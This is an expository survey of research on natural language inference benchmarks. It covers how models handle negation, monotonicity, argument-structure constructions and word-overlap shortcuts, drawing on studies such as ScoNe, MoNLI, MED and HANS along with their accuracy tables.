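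In NaN-NLI, the type of edit is a poor clue to the label, since adding or deleting a negation accounts for 32% of the edits in contradictions, 27% in entailments and 33% in neutral pairs. This makes the dataset useful for checking which shortcut a model relies on. When Truong and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI alone, most of its errors came from answering "entailment" too often, even though the premises contain many negative words. They attribute this to the very high overlap between the two sentences. The same model did best on contradictions in MultiNLI's own negated pairs and in Hossain and colleagues' set, as expected if it treats negation as a sign of contradiction. Overlap and negation can evidently push a model towards different answers, and overlap seems to have had more influence when the sentences were nearly identical.

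### Negations that cancel out or don't matter

She, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *ScoNe*, tested scope by varying the number of negations and whether each one affects the label. They made 1,202 groups of six pairs. In the group below, every hypothesis repeats the premise but changes "horse" to "racehorse". (The premises are slightly shortened.)

| Negations | Premise | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | The cowboy fell off a horse | Neutral |
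| One, irrelevant | The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | Neutral |
| Two, both irrelevant | He was not very old and was not proud that he fell off a horse | Neutral |
| Two, both relevant | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | Neutral |
| One, relevant | The cowboy did not fall off a horse | Entailment |
| One relevant, one irrelevant | He did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not too important | Entailment |

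A cowboy who fell off a horse may or may not have fallen off a racehorse, but one who didn't fall off any horse certainly didn't fall off a racehorse. One relevant negation therefore changes the label, and a second changes it back. Other groups replace a specific word with a more general one, which reverses all six labels. With only two labels, guessing would score 50%.

She and colleagues tested DeBERTa after ordinary NLI training on MultiNLI, ANLI and a fact-checking dataset. They then trained it further on MoNLI, a set of similar word replacements with at most one negation per sentence. They also prompted InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The InstructGPT figures come from the most successful prompt, which included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning:

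| Negations | DeBERTa, ordinary training | DeBERTa, with MoNLI added | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 96.2% | 99% |
| One, irrelevant | 86.0% | 87.5% | 97% |
| Two, both irrelevant | 81.5% | 99.5% | 98% |
| Two, both relevant | 91.0% | 8.9% | 89% |
| One, relevant | 5.0% | 100.0% | 69% |
| One relevant, one irrelevant | 5.0% | 100.0% | 43% |

After ordinary training, DeBERTa mislabeled 95% of the pairs in which exactly one negation mattered. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so DeBERTa was almost always answering as though the negation were absent.

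Adding MoNLI to the training data fixed this problem but created a new one. DeBERTa learned that a negation reverses the label, and it mostly ignored irrelevant negations, but it failed on 91% of the pairs with two relevant ones. MoNLI contains no such pairs, so training never penalized the model for treating two relevant negations like one. Adding Hossain and colleagues' pairs instead helped less, raising accuracy on pairs with one relevant negation from 5% to 37%.

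When She et al. added ScoNe's training examples to MoNLI, DeBERTa scored 100% in all six conditions. The test used word replacements that were absent from training, so memorizing particular word pairs could not explain the score. However, the model had been trained on the same six arrangements of negations.

InstructGPT's average of 82% is less impressive given that a rule that ignores every negation would average 67%. That rule gets four of the six conditions completely right and the other two completely wrong. InstructGPT also does better on those four conditions than on the other two, but the gap is smaller.

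The same model did much better at finishing short stories. In one, Glen either is or is not a fan of learning math and discovers that his new high school requires a calculus course. The model had to continue from "he". She and colleagues judged 92% of its endings coherent with no worked examples in the prompt and 95% with four. Writing a coherent ending is easier than choosing the one correct label, but the result indicates that InstructGPT could use a negation in ordinary text. The unfamiliar format may explain many of its NLI errors.

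### Do larger models handle negation better?

*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reported that making models larger barely improved their handling of negation. Vrabcová and colleagues reached a different conclusion with newer models. They took SNLI and FEVER-NLI, which pairs factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and removed the neutral pairs. They then gave each remaining premise two hypotheses that differ only in whether the main verb is negated. One hypothesis is true given the premise and the other is false, and the model has to answer "True" or "False" for each.

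About half of the negative hypotheses are true, so a model that always rejected them would do little better than chance. The researchers also translated the pairs into Czech, German and Ukrainian. They tested nine Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1.5 billion to 123 billion parameters.

Larger models generally had a smaller gap in accuracy between affirmative and negative hypotheses. They also gave opposite answers to the two hypotheses in a pair more often, as they should. Depending on the dataset, the smallest Llama model did this for 49% to 81% of pairs and the largest for 79% to 95%. The trend was strong on FEVER-NLI and much weaker on SNLI. There were exceptions; for instance, the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model sometimes did worse than the 12-billion one.

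SNLI's same-event convention may have weakened the trend. In this test, the convention makes "The man isn't holding an electric guitar" count as true when the premise describes a man holding a saxophone. The prompt didn't explain the convention, so a model could reasonably give a different answer.

Memorized test data could also distort the comparison. The Qwen models did unusually well on SNLI's affirmative English hypotheses, but not on the negative or translated ones. Vrabcová and colleagues wonder whether Qwen's training data included SNLI's test set. If so, the models' unfair advantage on the original sentences would make negation look harder for them than it is.

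### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The wording of a negation can matter more than the size of the model. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short premises such as "Savir must be at the party" and asked whether a conclusion followed, here that he will probably be there. They put the negation in the question, not in a hypothesis, and wrote it in two ways:

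| Model | "Is it incorrect/invalid…?" | "Is it not correct/not valid…?" |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 models | 52.3% | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.1% | 35.9% |

Hasan and colleagues treat the two wordings as equivalent, so the correct answer about Savir is "No" in both cases. But English speakers often use "Is it not correct that he will probably be there?" to request agreement, and someone who thinks he will be there would naturally answer "Yes". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity.

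The two Claude models appear to have understood the question that way. With "not", Sonnet answered "Yes" 84.5% of the time, up from 23.5% with the prefix. If the other reading is correct, Sonnet's score with "not" becomes 82.5% instead of 17.5%, and Opus's becomes 79.2% instead of 20.8%. Both are close to the models' scores with "incorrect" and "invalid". The gap is therefore weak evidence that these models reason badly about negation, and better evidence that a benchmark's wording can cause a model to score very low for a sensible interpretation. The small Qwen model barely changed, but only because it answered "Yes" to more than 80% of the questions in either form.

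### Repeating the answer to a negated question

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a failure that is harder to attribute to ambiguous wording. They tested question answering rather than NLI. Models first answered an ordinary question, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and then separately answered a negated version, such as "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would correctly answer the second question, but models often answered "Madrid" again.

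Yoon and colleagues built about 105,000 question pairs from six existing benchmarks, two of which use images. They wrote the negations with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", and counted only cases in which the model had answered the ordinary question correctly. These are the results for four of the eight models they tested:

| Model | Repeated its original answer |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 37.4% |
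| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 71.1% |

The first and last rows show the lowest and highest rates, and the two in between are for the commercial models tested. When models changed their answers, they nearly always gave the right kind of thing, such as another city. The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Knowing that Madrid is the capital should make it easier to exclude, so this suggests that the models were not using their knowledge to exclude it.

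These questions are very unnatural, and some people might also answer "Madrid", assuming that they had misread the question or that it contained a mistake. The rates also don't indicate NLI accuracy, because an NLI model labels a complete negated statement, whereas here the model has to produce an alternative answer.

Training can change this behavior. Yoon and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to move further from its original answer when it had been more confident in that answer. On new questions from the benchmark used in training, the share of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. On the other five benchmarks, it rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

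## What happens when a specific term is replaced by a more general one?

Replacing a word with a hypernym (a more general term) usually produces a sentence that the original entails. For example, "A dog runs" entails "An animal runs". "No" reverses the inference, so "No animal runs" entails "No dog runs", but "No dog runs" doesn't entail "No animal runs", because a cat may be running. To label such pairs reliably, a model has to know which word is more general and whether the rest of the sentence reverses the inference.

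| Context | Specific term | General term | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A dog runs | An animal runs | specific entails general |
| Negated | No dog runs | No animal runs | general entails specific |
| Directly after "every" | Every dog runs | Every animal runs | general entails specific |
| Later in an "every" sentence | Every child owns a dog | Every child owns an animal | specific entails general |
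| After "exactly one" | Exactly one dog runs | Exactly one animal runs | neither entails the other |

The monotonicity of a position in a sentence describes which replacements there keep a true sentence true. In an upward position, replacing a term with a more general one keeps the sentence true. In a downward position, replacing a term with a more specific one keeps it true. In a non-monotone position, neither replacement is guaranteed to keep it true.

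*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) explains that "no" and "few" create downward positions throughout the clause, and that "without", "hardly" and "if" also create downward positions. The replacement can also be a whole phrase. "New workers" is more specific than "workers", so "All workers joined" entails "All new workers joined". Adding "not" reverses the direction again, so "Not all new workers joined" entails "Not all workers joined".

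### Natural logic

Natural logic is a set of rules for working out such inferences from the words of a sentence, without first translating it into formulas. Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning developed a version for NLI in 2009 that uses seven relations. Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *NatLogAttack*, give an example of each and the label it produces when it holds between a premise and a hypothesis:

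| Relation | Example | What the two terms cover | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | mommy, mother | the same things | Entailment |
| Forward entailment | bird, animal | the second includes the first | Entailment |
| Reverse entailment | animal, bird | the first includes the second | Neutral |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | no overlap, and together everything | Contradiction |
| Alternation | bird, dog | no overlap, but not everything | Contradiction |
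| Cover | animal, nonhuman | some overlap, and together everything | Neutral |
| Independence | red, weak | none of the above | Neutral |

Suppose the premise is "All the kids run" and the hypothesis is "All the boys sleep". The first edit replaces "kids" with "boys". The relation between these words is reverse entailment, but "all" puts them in a downward position, so the relation between the sentences is forward entailment. If all the kids run, then all the boys run. The second edit replaces "run" with "sleep". The relation between these words is alternation, and their upward position leaves it unchanged. Combining forward entailment with alternation gives alternation, so the pair is a contradiction.

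The context can change the other relations too. "It is a bird" contradicts "It is a dog" because nothing is both. But "It is not a bird" and "It is not a dog" are neutral, because both are true of a horse and only the first is true of a dog.

### A shortcut that ordinary pairs don't expose

Imagine a model that answers "entailment" when the hypothesis has the more general word and "neutral" when it has the more specific one:

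| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog runs | An animal runs | Entailment | Entailment |
| An animal runs | A dog runs | Neutral | Neutral |
| No dog runs | No animal runs | Neutral | Entailment |
| No animal runs | No dog runs | Entailment | Neutral |

The model has learned that dogs are animals and labels every plain pair correctly, but it mislabels every negated pair. If 2% of the test pairs were negated, it would score 98%.

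Training data encourage this habit. General words are a clue to entailment in crowd workers' hypotheses, and *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) finds a similar pattern in two other datasets, Levy/Holt and EG. In both, the more general term tends to be in the hypothesis when the pair is an entailment and in the premise when it isn't. Counterexamples are very rare; Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences among the about 392,000 pairs in MultiNLI's training set.

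### MoNLI: the same swap with and without "not"

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built the Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI) dataset to isolate the reversal. They took sentences from SNLI's training data and replaced a noun in each with a hypernym or hyponym from WordNet that also occurs in that data. Each original sentence and its edited version gave two items, one in each direction. For instance, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", and the reverse pair is neutral.

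MoNLI has 1,476 plain items and 1,202 in which "not" applies to the replaced noun. Half of each group are entailments and half are neutral. Geiger and colleagues first tested models trained only on SNLI, then trained them further on some of the negated items:

| Model | SNLI test set | Plain items | Negated items | Negated items, after further training | SNLI test set, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
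| CBOW | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 95.5% | 65.9% |
| BiLSTM | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 96.2% | 56.9% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.0% | 90.5% |

Like DeBERTa on ScoNe after ordinary training, BERT answered almost exactly as though the "not" were absent. ESIM's errors were less consistent. If "not" had had no effect on its answers, ESIM would have scored about 13% on the negated items, which is 100% minus its score on the plain ones.

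Adding MultiNLI to the training data barely changed the results. About 18,000 of its pairs have a negation in both sentences, compared with 38 in SNLI, but few of those pairs seem to depend on a reversal.

The further training was very effective, and memorized word pairs can't explain the high scores, since the replaced nouns in the test items were absent from the training. But a very simple rule could explain them, because the training used *only* negated items. A model could get every such item right by switching to the rule "specific word, so entailment" and ignoring the "not". CBOW scored 95.5% even though it can't represent which part of a sentence "not" applies to, because it adds up word embeddings and ignores word order.

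CBOW, BiLSTM and ESIM also lost a lot of accuracy on SNLI, possibly because new behavior had replaced the old. BERT lost almost none, which suggests that its change was more selective. DeBERTa did well on both plain and singly negated pairs in ScoNe after training on MoNLI, which is better evidence that a model can learn when to reverse its answer. Geiger and colleagues' own test is narrow, since 152 of its 200 items involve the words "dog" or "building". They also altered BERT's internal states to find out how it reached its answers, because accuracy alone couldn't show this.

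MoNLI is now too easy for models fine-tuned on it. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) found that BERT-type models scored above 99% on several test subsets after training directly on MoNLI's negated items and ScoNe. To get a meaningful comparison, they trained the models on SNLI instead.

### MED: many kinds of reversal

MoNLI tests only one reversing word. Yanaka and colleagues covered many more in the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which has 5,382 pairs and two labels, entailment and non-entailment. A program marked the upward and downward parts of each sentence, and crowd workers rewrote one marked part to make it more specific. Under the rules of monotonicity, the label was entailment if the rewritten part was downward and non-entailment if it was upward.

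Three workers judged each of 15,339 pairs, and Yanaka and colleagues kept only the 3,354 on which all three agreed with the calculated label. They swapped premise and hypothesis in some of these to make more pairs, and added 1,314 from linguistics publications and older test sets. The strict filter should leave crowd-written pairs that people find clear. But the high rejection rate suggests that people often disagree with the rules, although some rejected sentences were just unnatural.

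| Model | Training data | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 66.1% | 42.1% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 71.1% | 45.2% |
| KIM | SNLI | 78.8% | 30.3% |
| BERT | SNLI | 50.1% | 46.8% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% |
| BERT | MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0% | 70.3% |
| Always the more common label | none | 65.5% | 63.3% |

Without extra training, the models that did best on upward pairs did worst on downward ones. KIM, which has access to WordNet, had the highest upward score and the lowest downward score among the models trained on SNLI. Its better knowledge of which word is more general seems only to have made its mistakes more consistent.

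BERT's habit on MED may have had more to do with length than with generality. Workers often made a phrase more specific by adding words, so the more specific sentence was often the longer one. Phrases with "or" separate the two properties, because "sang or danced" is longer than "sang" but more general. These are the results for BERT on pairs that differ by an "and" or "or" phrase:

| Added phrase | Position | Does the longer sentence follow from the shorter? | MultiNLI only | With HELP added |
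|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and…" | Upward | No | 94.3% | 88.0% |
| "or…" | Upward | Yes | 4.2% | 32.3% |
| "and…" | Downward | Yes | 24.5% | 40.6% |
| "or…" | Downward | No | 80.4% | 40.6% |

After training on MultiNLI alone, BERT did well only on pairs where the longer sentence doesn't follow from the shorter one. It was wrong 96% of the time on pairs like "Every man sang" and "Every man sang or danced", where the longer sentence does follow. It seems to treat extra words as a sign of non-entailment.

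HELP is a set of about 36,000 automatically generated monotonicity examples, with almost three times as many downward as upward ones. Adding it to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on downward examples by 47 points and lowered its accuracy on upward examples by 7. On 240 pairs in which two reversals cancel out, BERT's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 28.7%. DeBERTa made the same kind of mistake on ScoNe's double negations after training on single ones.

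Yanaka and colleagues also trained BERT on up to 5,000 HELP examples from one direction only. With more examples, it got better at that direction and worse at the other. They conclude that accuracy depends on which direction is more common in the training data, and that the models may not capture how a reversing word relates to the rest of the sentence. As further evidence, BERT gave the same answers when they changed "few" to "a few", which turns a downward position into an upward one.

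The conclusion that a model can't predict MED's labels from the hypotheses alone is less convincing. It is based on a hypothesis-only BERT trained on MultiNLI, which scored 24.4%. With only two labels, giving the opposite answer every time would have scored 75.6%, so the hypotheses do contain clues, but they point the opposite way from those in MultiNLI.

Later models performed more evenly on upward and downward pairs. *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning* (2021) reports good performance in both directions from a model built around sentence structure. Zheng and Zhu fine-tuned BERT on SNLI and HELP, and it scored 81.7% on downward pairs.

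### Using natural logic to find a model's errors

Zheng and Zhu's program, NatLogAttack, uses the same relations to generate test items aimed at a particular model. It starts from a pair that the model labels correctly and edits the hypothesis. To preserve an entailment, it makes the hypothesis more general. A parser identifies each position as upward or downward, so the program can substitute a hypernym in an upward position or a hyponym in a downward one. It can also add or delete modifiers. A language model ranks the results by fluency, and the program tries them until the model being tested makes an error or the program reaches 500 attempts.

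Other edits are meant to change the label by making the hypothesis more specific. The premise "She's wearing a nice big hat" entails that she is wearing a nice hat, but not that she is wearing a nice *straw* hat. RoBERTa still answered "entailment". This kind of edit doesn't always change the label, because a more specific hypothesis can still follow from the premise. If the premise is "A dog runs", changing the hypothesis from "An animal runs" to "A dog runs" leaves an entailment. Zheng and Zhu therefore counted an attack as successful only if most of the crowd workers who checked the new pair agreed with the intended label.

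On MED, the label-preserving attacks succeeded at similar rates in both directions, although the models had trained on HELP:

| Model | Direction | Successful attacks | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Upward | 57.9% | 30.1 |
| BERT | Downward | 56.0% | 55.4 |
| RoBERTa | Upward | 59.7% | 27.5 |
| RoBERTa | Downward | 52.3% | 40.2 |

The program searches for failures, so these error rates don't represent typical sentences. Some of its sentences are also odd, such as a hypothesis about an alien who did not throw tennis balls "on her cellphone". Another hypothesis became "A goose is a chordate", which a model may get wrong only because it doesn't know the word "chordate".

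### Models of 2025 and 2026

Few results for recent models are broken down by direction. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) tested how prompted models handle negation, using an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA". Qwen3-8B was almost always right when the two sentences described the same event. The test was not trivial for models of this size, since four of the seven tested scored below 60% when the events differed and the correct answer was "cannot be determined".

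However, two events match in this test only if their subjects, verbs and objects are identical, and Doan and colleagues deliberately left monotonicity out. Their results show that Qwen3-8B can use "not" correctly, but they don't show whether it would infer from "John did not visit France" that he did not visit Paris.

### Applying a sentence pattern to new words

Two studies from 2025 test a wider kind of generalization, in which a model must apply the meaning of a familiar sentence pattern to unusual words. Linguists call a pairing of form and meaning a construction. In the resultative construction, as in "He hammered the metal flat", the action causes the state that the adjective describes. People understand "I brushed my hair smooth" the same way, even though "brush" is a less typical verb here than "make".

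Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected real sentences with eight such constructions and wrote hypothesis templates that target their meanings:

| Construction | Premise | Hypothesis from template | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resultative | He hammered the metal flat | The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat | Contradiction |
| Caused motion | I threw the stone across the river | I caused the stone to move across the river by throwing it | Entailment |
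| Conative | I sipped at the Heineken | The Heineken was not the target of my sipping | Contradiction |
| Way-manner | I yawned my way back to the Narrow Neck | I traveled back to Narrow Neck without yawning | Contradiction |

A second set uses look-alikes, which have the same grammatical form but a different meaning. "I bought the apples fresh" has the same form as the hammering sentence, but buying the apples didn't make them fresh. A model that carries over the resultative meaning will get this wrong. These are the scores when the prompt contained no worked examples:

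| | Familiar constructions (435 items) | Look-alikes (99 items) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| o1 | 90% | 46% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 74% | 52% |
| People | 90% | 83% |

Three worked examples from the familiar set raised GPT-4o to 96% on that set but left it at 57% on the look-alikes. Examples from SNLI didn't help on either set.

The gap between people and models on the look-alikes is too large to be an accident of the small sample, but the human scores are generous because they measure agreement among the researchers themselves, who revised the hypotheses in the first set until agreement reached 90%. Some templates also add details, as in the look-alike hypothesis that the apples were "completely fresh before I bought them". A cautious reader might call that neutral because the premise doesn't establish "completely", but GPT-4o's answer, "contradiction", is clearly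 wrong. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current models would do.

Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, tried to close the gap with more training. They generated thousands of pairs for each of the eight constructions from templates such as "The [agent] [verb] the [patient] [end-state]", which yields "The chef chopped the carrots thin". They then fine-tuned two small models and tested them on both of Scivetti and colleagues' sets. They didn't fine-tune GPT-4o but gave it three of the new examples in its prompt:

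| Model | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | Look-alikes, before | Look-alikes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 57% | 66% | 33% | 39% |
| Mistral, 8 billion parameters | 49% | 63% | 36% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 91% | 64% | 65% |

What the small models learned from artificial sentences carried over to real sentences with the same constructions, but hardly at all to the look-alikes. On those, their accuracy stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface cues and have not learned what the constructions mean.

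A simpler explanation is that the training data covered the eight familiar constructions but not the look-alikes, so a model could always give "bought the apples fresh" a resultative meaning without being penalized in training. Many items were also easy to solve without understanding the construction. In a sample of 100, Mackintosh and colleagues found that entailed hypotheses sometimes nearly repeated the premise and that contradictions often depended on one word with the opposite meaning. Training on some look-alike patterns and testing on others would show whether the models can learn the distinction.

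## What happens when the hypothesis rearranges the premise's own words?

A hypothesis can contain nothing but words from the premise and still not follow from it. "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", although the two sentences use exactly the same words. A model that judges a pair by its shared words will get this wrong. McCoy and colleagues built HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, to find out whether models judge pairs this way. It targets three shortcuts, each of which leads a model to answer "entailment":

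| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is… | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made only of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | an unbroken string of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
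| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it. "The lawyer danced" appears as an unbroken string in its premise but is not a grammatical unit there, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and the subject of "danced" is the senator.

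MultiNLI's training data make all three shortcuts attractive:

| Shortcut | Training pairs it labels correctly | Training pairs it labels wrongly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The 261 counterexamples are weaker evidence against the overlap shortcut than they seem. In 133 of them, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can keep the shortcut and learn a separate rule for negation. That leaves 128 of about 393,000 pairs, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

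The counterexamples are also unevenly spread. Because the counts are nested, subtracting the second row from the first gives the pairs whose hypotheses reuse the premise's words but not as an unbroken string. The overlap shortcut fails on 18% of those pairs, compared with 5% of the pairs whose hypotheses are unbroken strings. The data therefore give a model more evidence against the shortcut when the hypothesis doesn't copy an unbroken string.

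### Building HANS

HANS tests three shortcuts, with ten templates for each. The shortcut gives the right label in five of them and the wrong label in the other five. Each template has 1,000 items, which makes 30,000 in total, half of them entailed. Items for a broader shortcut never fall under a narrower one, so the hypothesis in an overlap item is never an unbroken string of words from the premise.

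McCoy and colleagues controlled for two other reasons a model might get an item right or wrong. A model could reject "The book read the student" as absurd without looking at the premise, so they chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order. Some items depend on knowing how a verb can be used. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can tell only if it knows that a clause can follow "believed". They therefore used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each pattern an item requires in MultiNLI's training set.

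HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are often hard to tell apart in these sentences. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. If a model trained on three labels answers "neutral" or "contradiction", the answer counts as non-entailment. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

### Results by label

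McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. SPINN, the only one not discussed earlier, takes a grammatical analysis of each sentence as input and uses it to combine words into phrases.

| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
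| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Splitting the results by label shows that the models predicted "entailment" for almost every item. Each model's overall accuracy is close to 50%, about what guessing would produce.

Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so it can't distinguish a swapped sentence from an exact copy. ESIM processes the words in order but still got none of the swapped sentences right. SPINN did somewhat better than both on the subsequence and constituent items, which suggests that its grammatical analysis helped a little. MultiNLI must therefore contain some evidence against the shortcuts, but too little for most models to learn from.

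### What BERT got right

BERT's few successes were concentrated in certain templates. It labeled 39% of the non-entailed conjunctions correctly, its best result on the overlap items, and 0% of the subject-object swaps. To see how much the successes mean, it helps to compare how often BERT answered "entailment" for similar sentences that do and don't entail the hypothesis:

| Construction | Example that doesn't follow | "Entailment" when it follows | "Entailment" when it doesn't |
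|---|---|---|---|
| Clause after "because", "unless" and similar words | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 100% | 50% |
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 100% | 75% |
| Clause after "remembered", "said" and similar verbs | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | 99% | 78% |
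| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 77% | 61% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 100% | 100% |

BERT also rejected 23% of the conjunctions that do follow, which makes its result on conjunctions less impressive. It was best at distinguishing words like "because" from words like "unless", but it applied this distinction only to the clause directly after the word. "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" doesn't establish that either clause is true, yet BERT's accuracy was 0% on items that tested the second clause.

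### People also make errors, but different ones

HANS is harder for people than MultiNLI. Crowd workers labeled 76% of a sample correctly, compared with 92% for workers from the same marketplace on MultiNLI. Three linguists who hadn't heard of the project scored 97%. The 76% comes from 95 workers who answered all ten very easy check questions correctly; McCoy and colleagues excluded another 105 who didn't.

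Some subsequence items resemble sentences known to mislead readers. In an earlier experiment, people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some answered "yes" when asked whether Jerry played the violin.

The workers, however, did about equally well on both kinds of item, getting 75% of the entailed ones right and 77% of the others. BERT got nearly all of the entailed items right but few of the others. Balanced errors like the workers' are what we would expect from ordinary carelessness or confusion, not from always trusting shared words. These figures are averages over all the templates, so the workers may still have followed a shortcut on a few of the misleading ones.

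### Training on HANS-like items

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new items from the same 30 templates to MultiNLI's training data. BERT and ESIM scored between 99% and 100% on every part of HANS. Decomposable Attention still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap items right, as expected of a model that ignores word order. The other models could evidently already represent the difference, but training on MultiNLI alone had not led them to use it.

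But a model could get these scores by memorizing which label goes with which template. To check this, McCoy and colleagues trained models on most of the templates and tested them on the rest. They did this five times, withholding six templates each time. These are some of BERT's results:

| Withheld template | Correct label | After MultiNLI only | After adding other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
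| Clause after "said" | Not entailed | 22% | 98% |
| Sentence beginning with "probably" | Not entailed | 8% | 84% |
| Conjunction with the verb moved | Not entailed | 39% | 8% |
| Clause after "unless" | Not entailed | 50% | 100% |
| Clause after "because" | Entailed | 100% | 3% |
| Passive | Not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| Passive | Entailed | 100% | 0% |

BERT classified every subject-object swap correctly even though the added data contained none, so some of what it learned transferred.

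On passives, BERT replaced the old shortcut with a new one, giving every passive the one label it had seen with passives in the added data. When that data included only entailed passives, BERT labeled every non-entailed passive "entailment", and when it included only non-entailed passives, BERT got every entailed passive wrong.

The results for "because" and "unless" are worse in one respect, since the same model lost a distinction that BERT had at least partly made after training on MultiNLI alone. It had seen neither template in the added data, and it rejected nearly every item of both kinds. Its perfect score on "unless" therefore reflects a loss of understanding, which would not show without the entailed "because" items.

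A test from outside HANS gave similarly mixed results. It pairs comparisons that use the same words in a different order, such as "the cat is nastier than the dog" and "the dog is nastier than the cat." Training on the HANS-like data raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed comparisons from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller on long comparisons because most HANS sentences are short.

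Template sentences are also unusually easy to learn. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained several models directly on about 12,000 HANS items, and all of them quickly reached 100% accuracy. Training on the same number of items from PAWS, a set of question pairs with swapped words but no fixed templates, brought them to only around 90%.

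### Can a few hundred examples fix the problem?

BERT does well on other tests that require telling a subject from an object, so its 0% accuracy on swapped sentences is unlikely to come from a complete lack of grammatical information. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, compared two explanations. BERT may already represent the relevant grammar but not use it for NLI, because MultiNLI so rarely requires it, or its representations may lack the relevant information. If the first explanation is right, training on a few examples of one construction should improve its accuracy on others too.

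They made new pairs by taking a MultiNLI hypothesis as the premise and swapping its subject and object. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", labeled as not entailed. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MultiNLI and trained BERT 15 times at each size:

| Non-entailed HANS items | No added pairs | 101 pairs | 405 pairs | 1,215 pairs |
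|---|---|---|---|---|
| All overlap items | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clause | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Passive | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| All subsequence items | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| All constituent items | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |

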